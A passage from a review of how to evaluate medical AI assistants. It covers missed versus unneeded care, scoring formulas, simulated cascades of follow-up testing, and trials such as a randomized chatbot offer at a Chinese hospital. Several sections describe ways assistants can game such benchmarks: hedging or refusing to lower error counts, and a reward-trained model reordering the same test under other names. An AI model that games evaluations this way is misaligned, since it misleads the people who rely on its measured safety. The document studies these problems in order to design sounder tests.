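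### The case for giving missed care more weight

Wu and colleagues have good reasons to take omissions seriously. In the July 2026 version of their study, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent, depending on the AI system. Omissions caused more than 80 percent of these errors, compared with 77 percent in an earlier report. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than any of the language models did. An assistant that avoided unneeded tests by recommending very little could therefore be very dangerous.

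Omissions are also harder for other people to correct. A doctor can cross out an unneeded test in an assistant's plan, but nothing in the plan shows that a needed test is missing. In a randomized study, Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians write plans for these cases. Those with access to AI did better, but they often left out appropriate actions that the AI had suggested. They would have scored higher if they had included all its suggestions, although that strategy has an advantage when the score deducts so little for equivocal actions.

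Missed care can also do far more harm than unnecessary care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) argue that sending someone to a doctor too late can make them miss life-saving treatment, while sending them too early mainly uses up health care resources. They tested ChatGPT Health in January 2026 on vignettes for which three physicians had agreed on the correct level of urgency. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6 percent), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. In one asthma case, it identified an early sign of respiratory failure but then gave reasons to dismiss it.

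The clinicians who reviewed Farrow and colleagues' altered answers took a similar view. In all 18 ratings of under-triage errors, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or care. They judged the same in 72 percent of the ratings of over-triage errors, and most reviewers thought over-triage was unlikely to harm the patient.

This evidence strongly supports counting a missed emergency as many times worse than an unneeded visit, but its support for any particular ratio is weaker because both main figures depend heavily on the cases used.

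The 51.6 percent error rate comes from only four vignettes about two conditions. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for the other five. On four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. The error rate across both sets is 17 percent. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its users, because the researchers chose the conditions.

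NOHARM's cases come from physicians who already thought the patient might need a specialist, so it isn't surprising that omissions were often harmful. A short list of recommendations poses far less risk to a healthy 68-year-old asking about checkups. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their automated grader often counted an action as omitted if the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions involved counseling or follow-up, which a physician might not expect in an answer to a colleague.

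### Whether harm ratings include the cascade

Wu and colleagues asked raters whether an action's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. The raters considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost or the burden on the health system, although the question could in principle cover everything that might follow from an unneeded test. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that raters placed many wasteful actions in the equivocal category, where they count for very little.

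The published instructions don't mention false positives or follow-up procedures, so each rater apparently decided how far ahead to look. Raters probably looked further ahead when judging omissions. Leaving out a test harms the patient only through later events: the disease goes undetected, treatment comes late, and the patient gets worse. Physicians learn to think through those steps. An unneeded test can lead to harm through just as many steps, but the serious harms are rare and few doctors ever see them. A rater who thinks mainly of the ECG itself would reasonably call an unneeded one harmless.

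The rating scale adds to this problem by combining how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A missed test for a rare but deadly disease might get the most severe rating because of the possible outcome, while an unneeded ECG with a rare but deadly complication might get a 5.

Researchers could test how much this matters by giving half of a panel of raters figures on the follow-up care each test led to, where these exist, as they do for ECGs in Ontario. If those raters called more of the unneeded tests harmful than the other half did, the existing ratings would not fully account for the cascade of follow-up care.

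### Reporting the two error rates together

The simplest way to report both errors is to plot each assistant as a point, with its missed-care rate on one axis and its unnecessary-care rate on the other. This doesn't require deciding how bad each error is. A good assistant is near zero on both axes.

Two studies show what a single score can hide. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenEvidence, an AI system for physicians, on Ramaswamy's vignettes.

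| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
| Nonurgent cases over-triaged | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| All cases with one correct answer, share correct | 66% | 71% |

The two systems' overall accuracies differ by only 5 points, but OpenEvidence missed emergencies at a quarter of the other system's rate. Both over-triaged at about the same rate, so a greater tendency to send people to doctors can't alone explain OpenEvidence's better record on emergencies.

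The rates also depend on the information the user provides. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 34 percent of nonurgent cases when the vignette included test results or examination findings, but 95 percent when it included only symptoms. People at home usually have only symptoms to report, so the 95 percent figure is more relevant for a consumer product. In most of these errors, ChatGPT Health recommended a scheduled appointment, and in none did it recommend the emergency department.

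An assistant can artificially lower its rates of missed and unnecessary care by hedging, because a hedged answer might count as neither error. Refusals have a similar effect if the evaluation excludes them. OpenEvidence declined to choose a level of urgency in 65 of 960 responses, all for less urgent cases that described only symptoms, and Jia and colleagues calculated accuracy from the rest. They recommend treating refusals as a separate category, which is sensible because a refusal may send the user to a doctor anyway.

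A developer can also pick easy cases, such as the Choosing Wisely topics that models already handle well. The cases should therefore include ordinary tests that aren't on any published list of tests to avoid.

### Net benefit

A second method combines the two errors using a stated exchange rate:

net benefit = needed care recommended − (unneeded care recommended ÷ *k*)

where *k* is the number of unneeded recommendations that are as bad as one missed case. Setting *k* at 100 amounts to recommending care whenever the chance that the patient needs it is above about 1 percent.

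Suppose 1,000 people consult an assistant. Ten have an emergency, and the other 990 could safely stay home. The next table applies the error rates from the two triage studies to this group and compares the assistants with two simple rules. It counts every under-triaged emergency as missed and every over-triaged person as one unneeded visit.

| Unneeded visits as bad as one missed emergency | Everyone stays home | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence | Everyone sees a doctor |
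|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0 | −27.2 | −24.9 | −39.5 |
| 100 | 0 | −1.6 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 0 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Both assistants do worse than telling everyone to stay home if one missed emergency counts as much as 20 unnecessary visits, and worse than sending everyone to a doctor if it counts as much as 500. These results depend on the underlying rates, and the emergency rates come from four vignettes. But the two simple rules are worth including in any benchmark. NOHARM has a "do nothing" comparison but no equivalent for a plan that includes every possible action. If such a plan scored well, the benchmark would clearly be penalizing unneeded care too lightly.

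The score does not penalize an assistant for anything the formula leaves out. For example, if the exchange rate ignores cascades of follow-up care, an assistant that maximizes net benefit will recommend too many tests. A developer could also choose the exchange rate after seeing the results, or make unneeded care count for less by using a benchmark in which half of the patients need care.

A weighted score can be one-sided without looking that way. Ashrafi and colleagues graded AI systems on how well they judged whether proposed lung cancer treatments had enough support, using a safety score with six weighted parts. Five of the parts, worth 80 of the 100 points, reward a system for not endorsing bad or doubtful treatments. A system that rejected every treatment, including the 200 good ones among the 500 cases, would therefore score at least 80. One GPT-4o setup scored 90.1, although it never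 correctly identified a treatment as reasonable but in need of an oncologist's review. Ashrafi and colleagues found this failure by reporting each type of case separately.

### A limit on missed care

Another option is to set a maximum missed-care rate, say 2 percent, and rank the assistants that meet it by how little unneeded care they recommend. This method suits emergencies because no number of avoided visits can make up for exceeding the limit. It also prevents an assistant from ranking well by recommending almost nothing.

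An assistant can stay within a benchmark's overall limit on missed care even if all its misses are in one group of patients. If a benchmark has 1,000 cases that need care, a 2 percent limit permits 20 misses. If 15 of the 1,000 cases are severe asthma attacks, the assistant could miss every one and still pass. Each dangerous condition therefore needs its own limit.

Even if an assistant misses nothing, it takes about 150 independent cases to show with 95 percent confidence that its missed-care rate is below 2 percent. Sixteen versions of the same vignette that differ only in details such as the patient's race and sex do not count as 16 independent cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues' four emergency vignettes were enough to reveal a serious problem, but four vignettes are too few to show that an assistant is safe.

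The reverse design, which limits unneeded care and then minimizes missed care, makes more sense for screening advice to healthy people. An assistant could game it by staying just under the limit while recommending the unneeded tests that lead to the worst chains of follow-up tests and procedures, because an unneeded PSA test would count the same as an unneeded cholesterol test.

### Who should set the weights

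Benchmark developers currently set most of the weights. Physicians assign the points in HealthBench one rubric at a time. Wu and colleagues chose weights of 1, 8 and 24 because nearby values ranked the models in almost the same order. This stability isn't evidence that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones. Ashrafi and colleagues also found that small changes to their weights left the ranking unchanged, but their score would still give 80 points to a system that rejected everything.

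Clinicians disagree about how thorough a care plan should be. *CLR-voyance* (2026) describes two groups who reviewed AI plans for hospital patients. The group working on obesity considered the longer plans too aggressive, while the group working on spine problems valued the same thoroughness as protection against missing something. A benchmark that took its weights from only one of these groups would build in that group's preferences.

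Part of the disagreement is about facts that researchers can measure, such as how often an unneeded scan leads to surgery. The rest is about values, such as whether avoiding one missed cancer is worth 50 needless scans. Patients should help decide these questions because they would have the scans and the cancers, and clinicians should explain what each outcome is like. Developers shouldn't decide alone, since a missed emergency can lead to a lawsuit against them while the cost of an extra blood test falls on someone else.

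The exchange rate should also depend on the assistant's purpose, and the people who set it should publish it before anyone sees the results. They don't have to agree on one number. In the triage example, OpenEvidence does better than ChatGPT Health if a missed emergency is more than about 8 times as bad as an unneeded visit, and hardly anyone would dispute that it is. Whether OpenEvidence also does better than sending everyone to a doctor depends on whether the number is closer to 100 or 500, and reasonable people could easily disagree about that.

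## Building a simulated evaluation that follows the cascade

A benchmark that scores an assistant's plan stops before the patient has any of the tests. A research team can estimate what would happen next, without involving real patients, by simulating the tests and the care that follows them. The team would work through seven steps:

1. Choose cases, including many in which the patient needs no test, visit or treatment.
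2. Collect open-ended plans from the assistant and from reference physicians.
3. Extract every test, visit and referral, and record whether the advice was firm or conditional.
4. Label each one as appropriate, inappropriate or uncertain for that patient.
5. Price each one.
6. Simulate the results and the follow-up care.
7. Estimate how much follow-up care the assistant's extra recommendations would induce.

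The existing evaluations described here cover most of these steps separately, but none follows a healthy patient from an unneeded test to the end of the cascade.

### Choosing cases

In most existing simulations, every patient is sick. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the researchers could not measure false positives, as they acknowledge. *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a test set of 300 rare-disease cases. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 30 cases based on real patients. It excluded cases that seemed overly simple, which may have removed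 patients who needed very little.

These choices make sense for testing diagnostic skill, but they hide the harm of extra testing. If every patient has a serious disease, one more test is often a reasonable way to look for it.

Perhaps half of the cases in a cascade evaluation should need no action. Matched pairs like those in Ariel's experiment would show whether the assistant responds to the detail that justifies a test. The team can weight the results by how often each kind of patient uses the assistant. If 200 independent cases don't call for an ECG and the assistant recommends one in 30 percent of them, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Running each case several times would also show how consistent the assistant's advice is.

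### Collecting the plans

The prompts should resemble what users type. A healthy 68-year-old is more likely to ask what to have checked than whether an ECG is appropriate for someone at low cardiovascular risk.

The prompt's format can also inflate the number of tests. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur's team asked each model for three possible diagnoses and the tests needed to confirm each one. GPT-5 suggested about 19 tests per case, while OpenBioLLM, a medical model, suggested a median of 3 in English. A doctor would rarely order every test for three competing diagnoses at once, so some of GPT-5's 19 tests are probably due to the prompt.

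The language of the prompt may matter too. The median complete workup by the Polish model Bielik cost 270 zloty when the cases were in Polish and 524 zloty when they were in English, so the team should test an assistant in the languages its users speak.

The assistant also needs a chance to ask questions. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft used a language model as a "gatekeeper" that had the full case file and revealed a finding only when someone asked for it. The physicians in the study used the same chat interface as the AI systems, so both could obtain the same information. The models in Aran's comparison could not ask questions.

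A gatekeeper answers more reliably than a worried patient. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients varied far less than real people, so some conversations should use messages that real people wrote, including some that leave out an important symptom.

### Extracting the orders

Software must then turn each plan into a list of orders. Hsu and colleagues use a language model to collect every test a plan requests, wherever it appears, and split combined entries into separate tests. This works for their simulated doctors, who order tests directly, but a flat list leaves out the conditions often attached to advice for patients.

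Suppose the assistant tells the 68-year-old to ask for a cholesterol test, to have an ECG if palpitations develop, and not to bother with a chest X-ray. The list should record the cholesterol test as firm advice, the ECG as conditional and the X-ray as advised against. If the patient in the case file has no palpitations, the ECG doesn't count as a recommendation. Vaguer advice, such as "you could discuss an ECG with your doctor", has no condition to check, so it needs its own category and probably a lower uptake rate.

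The software also has to recognize the same test under different names. When Hsu and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it for useful tests, it sometimes ordered an equivalent test again under another name, so they added a penalty for repeats. When they gave partial credit for tests that only resembled the right ones, the matching was too loose, and the model learned to order similar tests that didn't improve the diagnosis. Two orders should therefore count as the same test only if a clinician would accept one in place of the other.

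### Labeling each order

Published guidelines can supply many of the labels. For imaging, the American College of Radiology's Appropriateness Criteria rate each type of scan for a given condition as "usually appropriate", "may be appropriate" or "usually not appropriate". *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (Tziakouri and Menolascina, 2025) reports that the criteria covered 257 topics in September 2025, and turns those for 30 conditions into about 1,800 labeled examples.

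About 64 percent of those examples are labeled "usually not appropriate", so the criteria can identify a lot of unneeded imaging. But a model that always gave that answer would be right about 64 percent of the time. Tziakouri and Menolascina therefore used a score that gives the three ratings equal weight. A small model trained to reproduce both the experts' reasoning and their ratings scored 18 percent higher than a baseline trained on the ratings alone.

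They also left out examples on which the experts had not reached consensus. Leaving them out is reasonable when training a model, but an evaluation should keep them because disputed topics produced most of the errors in Ariel's experiment. The criteria don't cover blood tests or referrals, and they rate each scan without estimating the care that would follow it.

A panel can label the orders that no guideline covers. A standard way to do this is the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed in the 1980s. Typically, nine experts rate each order for a particular kind of patient from 1 to 9, meet to discuss their differences, and then rate it again. The order is appropriate if the median rating is 7 to 9, inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, and uncertain if it is in between. The order is also uncertain, whatever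 the median, if the panel disagrees, which for nine experts usually means at least three ratings of 1 to 3 and at least three of 7 to 9. For example, the ratings 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8 have a median of 7, but the order is uncertain.

The panel should not know whether a physician or an assistant proposed an order. It should have any available figures on follow-up care, because raters may otherwise judge a test only by its immediate effects.

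The question raters are asked also matters, because safety ratings alone can miss large differences in redundant testing. In the MedAction study, a clinician reviewed 300 simulated workups without knowing which model had produced them. The clinician judged 49.1 percent of one model's tests redundant, compared with 35.8 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini and 18.4 percent for the model trained on MedAction's data. The share of tests rated safe was between 86 and 90 percent for all three.

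### Pricing the orders

Prices are the best-developed part of existing simulations. Nori and colleagues charged $300 for each physician visit. For tests, they used a language model to find standard US billing codes, which worked for more than 98 percent of the tests, and took prices from a large health system's published list.

Each simulated doctor could order a test, see the result and then order another, so the total includes follow-up tests. The researchers compared 21 physicians with ordinary language models and with MAI-DxO, a system in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One of the five argues for cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help.

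| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The MAI-DxO rows all use o3 as the underlying model. With a budget, the system was about as accurate as o3 alone at less than a third of the cost, so most of o3's spending wasn't needed to reach the diagnosis. In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic reaction, ordered a brain MRI among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

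*Science* published a later version of the study in October 2026. MAI-DxO scored 83 percent on the same benchmark and 80 percent on a separate set of emergency cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians who used textbooks and the internet, and that its workups cost less. In the earlier version, the system was four times as accurate as physicians who could not look anything up, so access to references may have helped the physicians considerably.

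Hsu and colleagues used Medicare fee schedules to price the tests in 100 of their rare-disease cases. Their best model's tests averaged $1,011 a case, and it diagnosed 70 percent of the cases correctly. The tests ordered by the model they had started from averaged $841 a case, but it diagnosed only 46 percent correctly, so its tests cost more per correct diagnosis, about $1,830 compared with $1,440.

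Costs from different benchmarks aren't comparable, because the cases and price lists differ. Within one benchmark, prices can show which assistant orders more expensive care, as in Aran's comparison. But Nori's and Hsu's simulations end with the diagnosis, so they don't include the cost of treatment or complications.

### Simulating what follows

Before any testing, the team needs to decide which conditions each simulated patient has. A patient might have atrial fibrillation, a harmless thyroid nodule, or a prostate cancer that will never cause symptoms. The share of patients with each condition should come from studies of similar people.

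The software then runs each patient twice, once with the assistant's plan and once with the reference plan. It draws each test result using the test's sensitivity and specificity, and adds incidental findings at published rates. After an abnormal result, either clinicians choose the next step or the software applies rules based on clinicians' behavior. Each run continues until nothing is left to follow up.

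The difference between the two runs is the induced care. The team also knows which patients were really sick, so it can tell which of that care helped. It can also identify which patients were overdiagnosed, which is impossible for most real patients.

A simulation's quality depends heavily on how it handles orders for tests that aren't in the case file. In MedAction, the simulator replies that the test is unavailable, so an unneeded test can't produce a false positive or an incidental finding. Nori's team first tried a similar reply but found that doctors and models could take it as a hint that they were on the wrong track. Their gatekeeper now invents a realistic result that fits the rest of the case.

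Invented results solve the problem of hints but probably include too few incidental findings, because a result that fits the rest of the case is unlikely to mention an unrelated nodule. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged only 8 as potentially problematic, but they were looking mainly for clues to the diagnosis, not checking whether incidental findings were as common as in real patients.

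The team can check how much this matters by running the simulation with and without incidental findings. At the rates in the earlier meta-analysis of adults without symptoms, if an assistant prompted 100 unneeded MRI scans, 4 to 13 people would have a potentially serious finding. A simulator without incidental findings would leave out all the follow-up care that those findings lead to.

Language models can also simulate ordinary laboratory results. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues had models generate missing values for patients in datasets on diabetes, hepatitis C and kidney disease. GPT-4o's values were fairly close to the real distributions, with average distances of 0.08 to 0.13 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. This doesn't show that the models simulate rare abnormalities accurately, or that they generate realistic combinations of results for a single patient.

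To get varied results, the researchers told the models to generate values both as if the patient had the disease and as if the patient didn't. A cascade simulation must weight these two sets by how common the disease is. In the earlier example of screening 1,000 people for atrial fibrillation, 10 had the condition and 44 tested positive. If the simulator drew half of its results from people with the condition, about 487 would test positive instead of 44, and the simulation would greatly overestimate the follow-up tests and procedures.

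Before using the simulation on new tests, the team should check that it reproduces a cascade that researchers have already measured. In the large study of routine ECGs, about 22 percent of tracings were abnormal. If simulated doctors ordered one follow-up service for each abnormal tracing, they would order 22 per 100 people, more than three times the 6.1 extra events in the Medicare study, which would mean they were too quick to investigate. Passing this check wouldn't guarantee accurate results for blood tests, but nobody should rely on the simulation for those if it fails.

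### Estimating induced events

A full simulation takes a lot of work. A simpler estimate combines the assistant's measured recommendation rates with published cascade rates:

induced events per 1,000 conversations = 1,000 × sum over tests of [(assistant's rate − reference rate) × uptake × events per test]

The assistant's rate is the share of conversations in which the assistant recommends the test, and the reference rate is the share in which the reference physicians recommend it. Events per test is the number of extra follow-up events that each additional test leads to, taken from studies with a comparison group.

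Suppose 1,000 healthy 68-year-olds ask an assistant what to have checked. It recommends an ECG to 30 percent of them, reference physicians would recommend one to 10 percent, and half of the people who receive the recommendation have the test. All three figures are assumptions. Then

extra tests = 1,000 × (0.30 − 0.10) × 0.50 = 100

These tests would lead to about 6 extra events within 90 days at the Medicare rate of 6.1 per 100 ECGs, or about 12 at the Ontario rate.

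Serious complications would be rare, at about one for every 400,000 conversations, using the earlier estimate of one for about every 40,000 people tested. But if 1 percent of these people have undiagnosed atrial fibrillation, the 100 extra ECGs would find about one case. The formula counts events whether or not they help, so the team needs to report such benefits alongside the total.

The calculation assumes that people follow the reference physicians' advice at the same 50 percent rate. This is fair for comparing two advisers, but it doesn't give the change from having no assistant. Suppose doctors would otherwise order an ECG for 100 of the 1,000 people, and all 100 would have it. If the assistant recommends an ECG to those 100 people and 200 others, half of the 300 have one, an increase of only 50. If its 300 recommendations are unrelated to what doctors would do, 150 people have an ECG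 on its advice and another 70 have one anyway, an increase of 120.

Recommending some tests, such as PSA tests in older men, has much greater consequences than recommending an ECG. There is no usable figure for what follows most of the blood tests that assistants often add. Entering zero would make a routine blood panel look free of consequences, so the team should instead report how many extra tests it could not follow further.

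The team should also calculate the sum separately for people who need a test and people who don't. Otherwise, an assistant that recommended 100 unneeded ECGs and failed to recommend 100 needed ones could appear to have no effect. The published cascade rates also come from people with no apparent reason to have the test, so they don't apply to someone with palpitations.

### How much the estimate can vary

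The next table varies one input at a time, then several together. It uses the Medicare rate except where it gives the Ontario rate.

| Inputs | Extra ECGs per 1,000 conversations | Extra events |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original example | 100 | 6.1 |
| Assistant recommends an ECG to 15% | 25 | 1.5 |
| Assistant recommends an ECG to 50% | 200 | 12.2 |
| Reference rate of 0% | 150 | 9.2 |
| Reference rate of 20% | 50 | 3.1 |
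| Uptake of 10% | 20 | 1.2 |
| Uptake of 80% | 160 | 9.8 |
| Ontario cascade rate | 100 | 12.0 |
| Rates of 15% and 10%, uptake of 10% | 5 | 0.3 |
| Rates of 50% and 0%, uptake of 80%, Ontario cascade rate | 400 | 48.0 |

The last two rows differ about 160-fold, but the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. Suppose the difference in recommendation rates is between 5 and 50 percentage points, uptake is between 10 and 80 percent, and the cascade rate is between the Medicare and Ontario figures. If these quantities vary independently, and each range covers 95 percent of the plausible values on a logarithmic scale, the 95 percent range for the result is roughly 0.8 to 19 events per 1,000 conversations.

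The difference in recommendation rates accounts for just over half of this uncertainty, and uptake accounts for most of the rest. The cascade rate contributes less than 5 percent, but that figure is probably too low, because both studies were observational and could share some of the same errors.

A simulation can measure the difference in recommendation rates quite precisely. If that difference were exactly 20 percentage points, the range would narrow to between 1.6 and 14 events, and most of the remaining uncertainty would come from uptake.

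Vague advice also adds some uncertainty. Suppose the 30 percent of conversations in which the assistant recommends an ECG consist of 18 percent in which it recommends the test directly and 12 percent in which it only suggests discussing one with a doctor. If 20 percent of the people who read the vaguer advice have the test, the number of extra ECGs falls from 100 to 64. It would fall to 40 if the team ignored the vague advice.

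### Price and harm

Nori and colleagues use price as a stand-in for the many reasons not to order a test, including invasiveness and delay. This is enough to discourage a simulated doctor from ordering every available scan, but it works less well for cheap tests that lead to a lot of further care.

If one assistant prompts 200 extra ECGs and another prompts 100 extra PSA tests in older men, the ECGs cost $4,600 at about $23 each and the PSA tests cost $2,200 at about $22 each. But the ECGs would lead to about 12 extra events at the Medicare rate, while the PSA tests would lead to 31 to 39 at the rates for older veterans, or 19 to 26 without repeat PSA tests. The comparison is rough because the studies had different patients and follow-up periods, but the PSA tests would probably cause more follow-up care despite costing about half as much. A team can rank assistants by the total price of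 the extra tests and again by induced events to see whether the order changes.

Scoring advice by its effect on health would avoid the problem. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* does this with estimates of the life-years each preventive service would add for a particular patient. A model's score is the average gain per service it prioritizes. The median score ranged from 1.1 to 1.76 life-years, depending on the patient and the length of the visit.

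The 12 or 13 services available for each patient all had a favorable recommendation from the US Preventive Services Task Force, so no model could choose an unneeded test or lose points for causing harm.

Averaging also rewards short lists. Suppose three services would add 2, 1 and 0.5 life-years. A model that chooses only the best one scores 2, while a model that chooses all three scores about 1.2, even though its patient gains 3.5 life-years. In the study, the models and physicians that prioritized more services tended to have lower scores, with correlations between −0.74 and −0.97. A cascade evaluation should instead add up the effects of the whole plan, with negative values for tests expected to do more harm than good.

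### Whether the reference is right

The estimate also depends on whose rate is used as the reference. In Nori's study, o3 spent $4,887 more per case than the physicians. If the physicians' spending were the standard, all of that would count as excess, although o3 found the right diagnosis about four times as often. The physicians spent less partly because they never reached some diagnoses. But o3's spending would be a poor standard too, because MAI-DxO's results with a budget show that o3 could have reached a similar number of diagnoses for much less.

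Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur's team used a stricter reference. For each plausible diagnosis, physicians listed the tests necessary to confirm it and added up their cost using Warsaw hospital price lists. Among workups that included all the tests needed to confirm a plausible diagnosis, GPT-5 overtested in 100 percent in both English and Polish, and OpenBioLLM overtested in 45.8 percent in English.

The 100 percent figure overstates the problem because the study appears to count any cost above the minimum as overtesting, so one extra blood test would count the same as an unnecessary MRI. A test that is unnecessary for confirming one diagnosis might also be useful for ruling out another. The size of the excess is more informative. GPT-5's complete workups in Polish had a median cost of 1,201 zloty and a median excess of 827 zloty, so much of the spending went beyond the minimum.

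Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues sensibly left out incomplete workups, because a model that omits a necessary test can look economical. In English, GPT-5 named the correct final diagnosis in 96.7 percent of cases and OpenBioLLM in 63.3 percent. But the study didn't simulate follow-up care, so it can't show which of GPT-5's extra tests would have mattered to the patients.

A cascade evaluation should compare the care an assistant triggers against at least two standards, such as what practicing physicians recommend and what a guideline or expert panel considers appropriate. These may differ widely. Tziakouri and Menolascina cite a 2009 study in which fewer than 1 percent of clinicians used the radiology criteria as a primary reference. If an assistant leads to more care than either standard supports, the finding is much harder to dismiss.

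Simulated physicians would cost less than a panel of real ones, but they may agree with each other too much, which could hide real disagreement about whether a test is appropriate. The preventive-care study gave models the profiles of 137 physicians, with varied ages, experience and types of practice. On a five-point scale, the models' ratings had typical standard deviations of 0.40 to 0.55, compared with 0.77 to 1.39 for the real physicians. Their priorities also differed. Only 8.8 percent of the simulated physicians gave a high rating to diet, exercise and weight in short visits, compared with 38 percent of the real ones.

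### Whether longer answers count as more care

Assistants write much longer plans than physicians do, so extraction errors can inflate their recommendation rates. Suppose an assistant recommends an ECG in 30 percent of its answers and mentions one without recommending it in another 50 percent. If the software counts a tenth of those mentions as recommendations, the measured rate is 35 percent. If physicians recommend an ECG in 10 percent of their plans and only mention one in another 5 percent, the same error raises their measured rate to 10.5 percent. For every 100 extra ECGs, the evaluation would then report about 122, entirely because the assistant more often mentions ECGs without recommending them.

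Short plans can cause the opposite error. A physician who writes "routine bloods" may mean five tests, which the software might count as one. Nori's gatekeeper prevents this by refusing vague requests, so physicians and models must both name each test.

To measure the effect of length, the team can rewrite a sample of physicians' plans in the assistant's style, and some of the assistant's plans as brief clinical notes, without changing the orders. The software should extract the same tests from both versions. If it finds more in the longer ones, the team can correct the software before comparing the assistant with physicians. People should also check a sample by hand, including answers that explain why the patient doesn't need a test.

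## Measuring induced care in trials and health records

A simulation has to assume how many people act on an assistant's advice, and in the ECG example that assumption caused most of the remaining uncertainty. Researchers can measure the effect of the advice only by comparing the care of people who have access to an assistant with the care of similar people who don't.

### Why users' records aren't enough

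The easy comparison is between people who use an assistant and people who don't. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) makes this comparison for Ash, a mental health chatbot, among people with chronic conditions. In the previous six months, 9.5 percent of active users had gone to urgent care at least twice, compared with 23.3 percent of non-users. Ash may have helped some of them, but people who keep using a health app may be better organized or less ill than people who don't, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

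Comparing an AI system's advice with the physician's final orders also doesn't show whether the advice led to those orders. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025), the Cedars-Sinai study of video visits, found that the AI system and the physician agreed in 56.8 percent of 461 visits. The researchers didn't know whether the physicians had looked at the advice, so a physician who ordered a suggested test may have thought of it independently.

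### Ways to randomize

Randomly giving some patients access to an assistant removes the differences between people who choose to use one and people who don't. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults on the Google Health App. The trial compared a simpler chatbot with two versions of an assistant that helps people prepare for a doctor's visit. People with the specialized versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. But they answered the survey right after the conversation, so their answers can't show whether they later asked for more tests. The control group also had a chatbot, so even a longer study would show only which design led to more care, not how much care chatbots cause.

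Randomizing patients works badly when the assistant advises clinicians, because a clinician who learns something from it will use it with patients in both groups. Researchers can randomize clinicians instead, although colleagues in the same building may still pass on what they learn. Randomizing whole clinics mostly prevents this but leaves fewer units to compare, so the groups are more likely to differ by chance.

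*Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms* describes a trial that randomized whole primary care facilities. Some received decision software and a device that measures blood oxygen, some received only the device, and the rest continued usual care. The device-only group let the researchers separate the effect of the software from that of the device. A trial of an assistant that comes with staff training needs a training-only group for the same reason.

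Many people already have a chatbot, and researchers can't take it away. They can still invite a random half of a group to use one before a visit. They then compare everyone they invited with everyone they didn't, including people who ignored the invitation, and estimate

effect on users = difference in outcome ÷ difference in the share who used the assistant

This assumes that the invitation affects care only by getting people to use the assistant. The result applies only to people who would use it because they were invited.

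An organization that wants every clinic to have the assistant can introduce it to clinics in random order, as the Australian trial did with its new strategy for ruling out heart attacks. Researchers should compare clinics within the same month, since testing rises and falls with the seasons. They should also assign each cascade to the date of the first visit, because a patient seen just before the switch may have follow-up tests after it. This design suits short cascades better than long ones, because eventually no clinics without the assistant remain for comparison.

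### Extra tests at a Chinese hospital

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, used random invitations at a large public hospital in Sichuan. Over a month in 2025, half of the patients who booked online with 117 of the hospital's physicians received a link to a chatbot and a message encouraging them to use it. Patients used it before 17 percent of these visits. The researchers linked the conversations to the hospital's records.

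| Outcome | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect on users |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visit includes a diagnostic test (23% without the offer) | +2.7 points | +16 points |
| Visit includes a prescription (87% without the offer) | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Patient returns within two weeks | −1.2 points | −7 points |

This is the most direct evidence that an assistant's advice leads to tests. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about 1.6 points on the 2.7-point estimate and about 9 points on the estimate for users. Patients mentioned tests in only 8.5 percent of their messages, but the chatbot brought them up in 58.2 percent of its replies and almost always recommended them without caution. Most conversations had a single exchange, so roughly 55 of every 100 users received such a recommendation. If 16 of those 55 had a test as a result, about three in ten recommendations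 led to one.

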